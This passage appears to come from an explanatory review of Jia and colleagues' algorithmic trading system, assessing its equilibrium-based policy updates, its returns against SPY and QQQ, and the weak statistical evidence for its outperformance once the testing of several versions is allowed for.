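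The system makes 50 updates with a step size of 0.25, which move it only part of the way towards this equilibrium. In the example above, these updates would raise the better policy's weight relative to the other's by only about 0.6%, unless the profits are rescaled first. Jia and colleagues say they use these methods to manage a pool of policies and do not model the market as a literal game. The estimated gap to equilibrium in their system therefore does not measure what a rival trader could gain.

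Jia and colleagues repeatedly trained the system on about a year of data and tested it on the following 21 trading days. Between 2014 and early 2024, it earned 19.6% a year, compared with 11.7% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, but it did no better than QQQ, a fund that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100. A simple regression model had a much higher score than the system in 24 of the test periods, though it took more market risk. Its portfolio moved by about 1.1% when the market moved by 1%, compared with about 0.6% for the system's.

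Two tests that correct for trying several models gave p-values of 0.68 and 0.50, far from significant. Jia and colleagues conclude that they have not established superior market timing. However, the published test statistic matches the latest version's average daily gain over an earlier version of the same system, so the tests appear to compare those two versions and to provide little evidence on whether the latest one beat SPY.

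Based on the other published figures, the system's average yearly gain over SPY was roughly 0.54 times the yearly variability of that gain. Over ten years, that puts the average gain about 1.7 standard errors above zero, which is borderline even for a single strategy chosen in advance. The system was the latest of several versions, and the more versions researchers try, the more likely it is that one of them does this well by luck.
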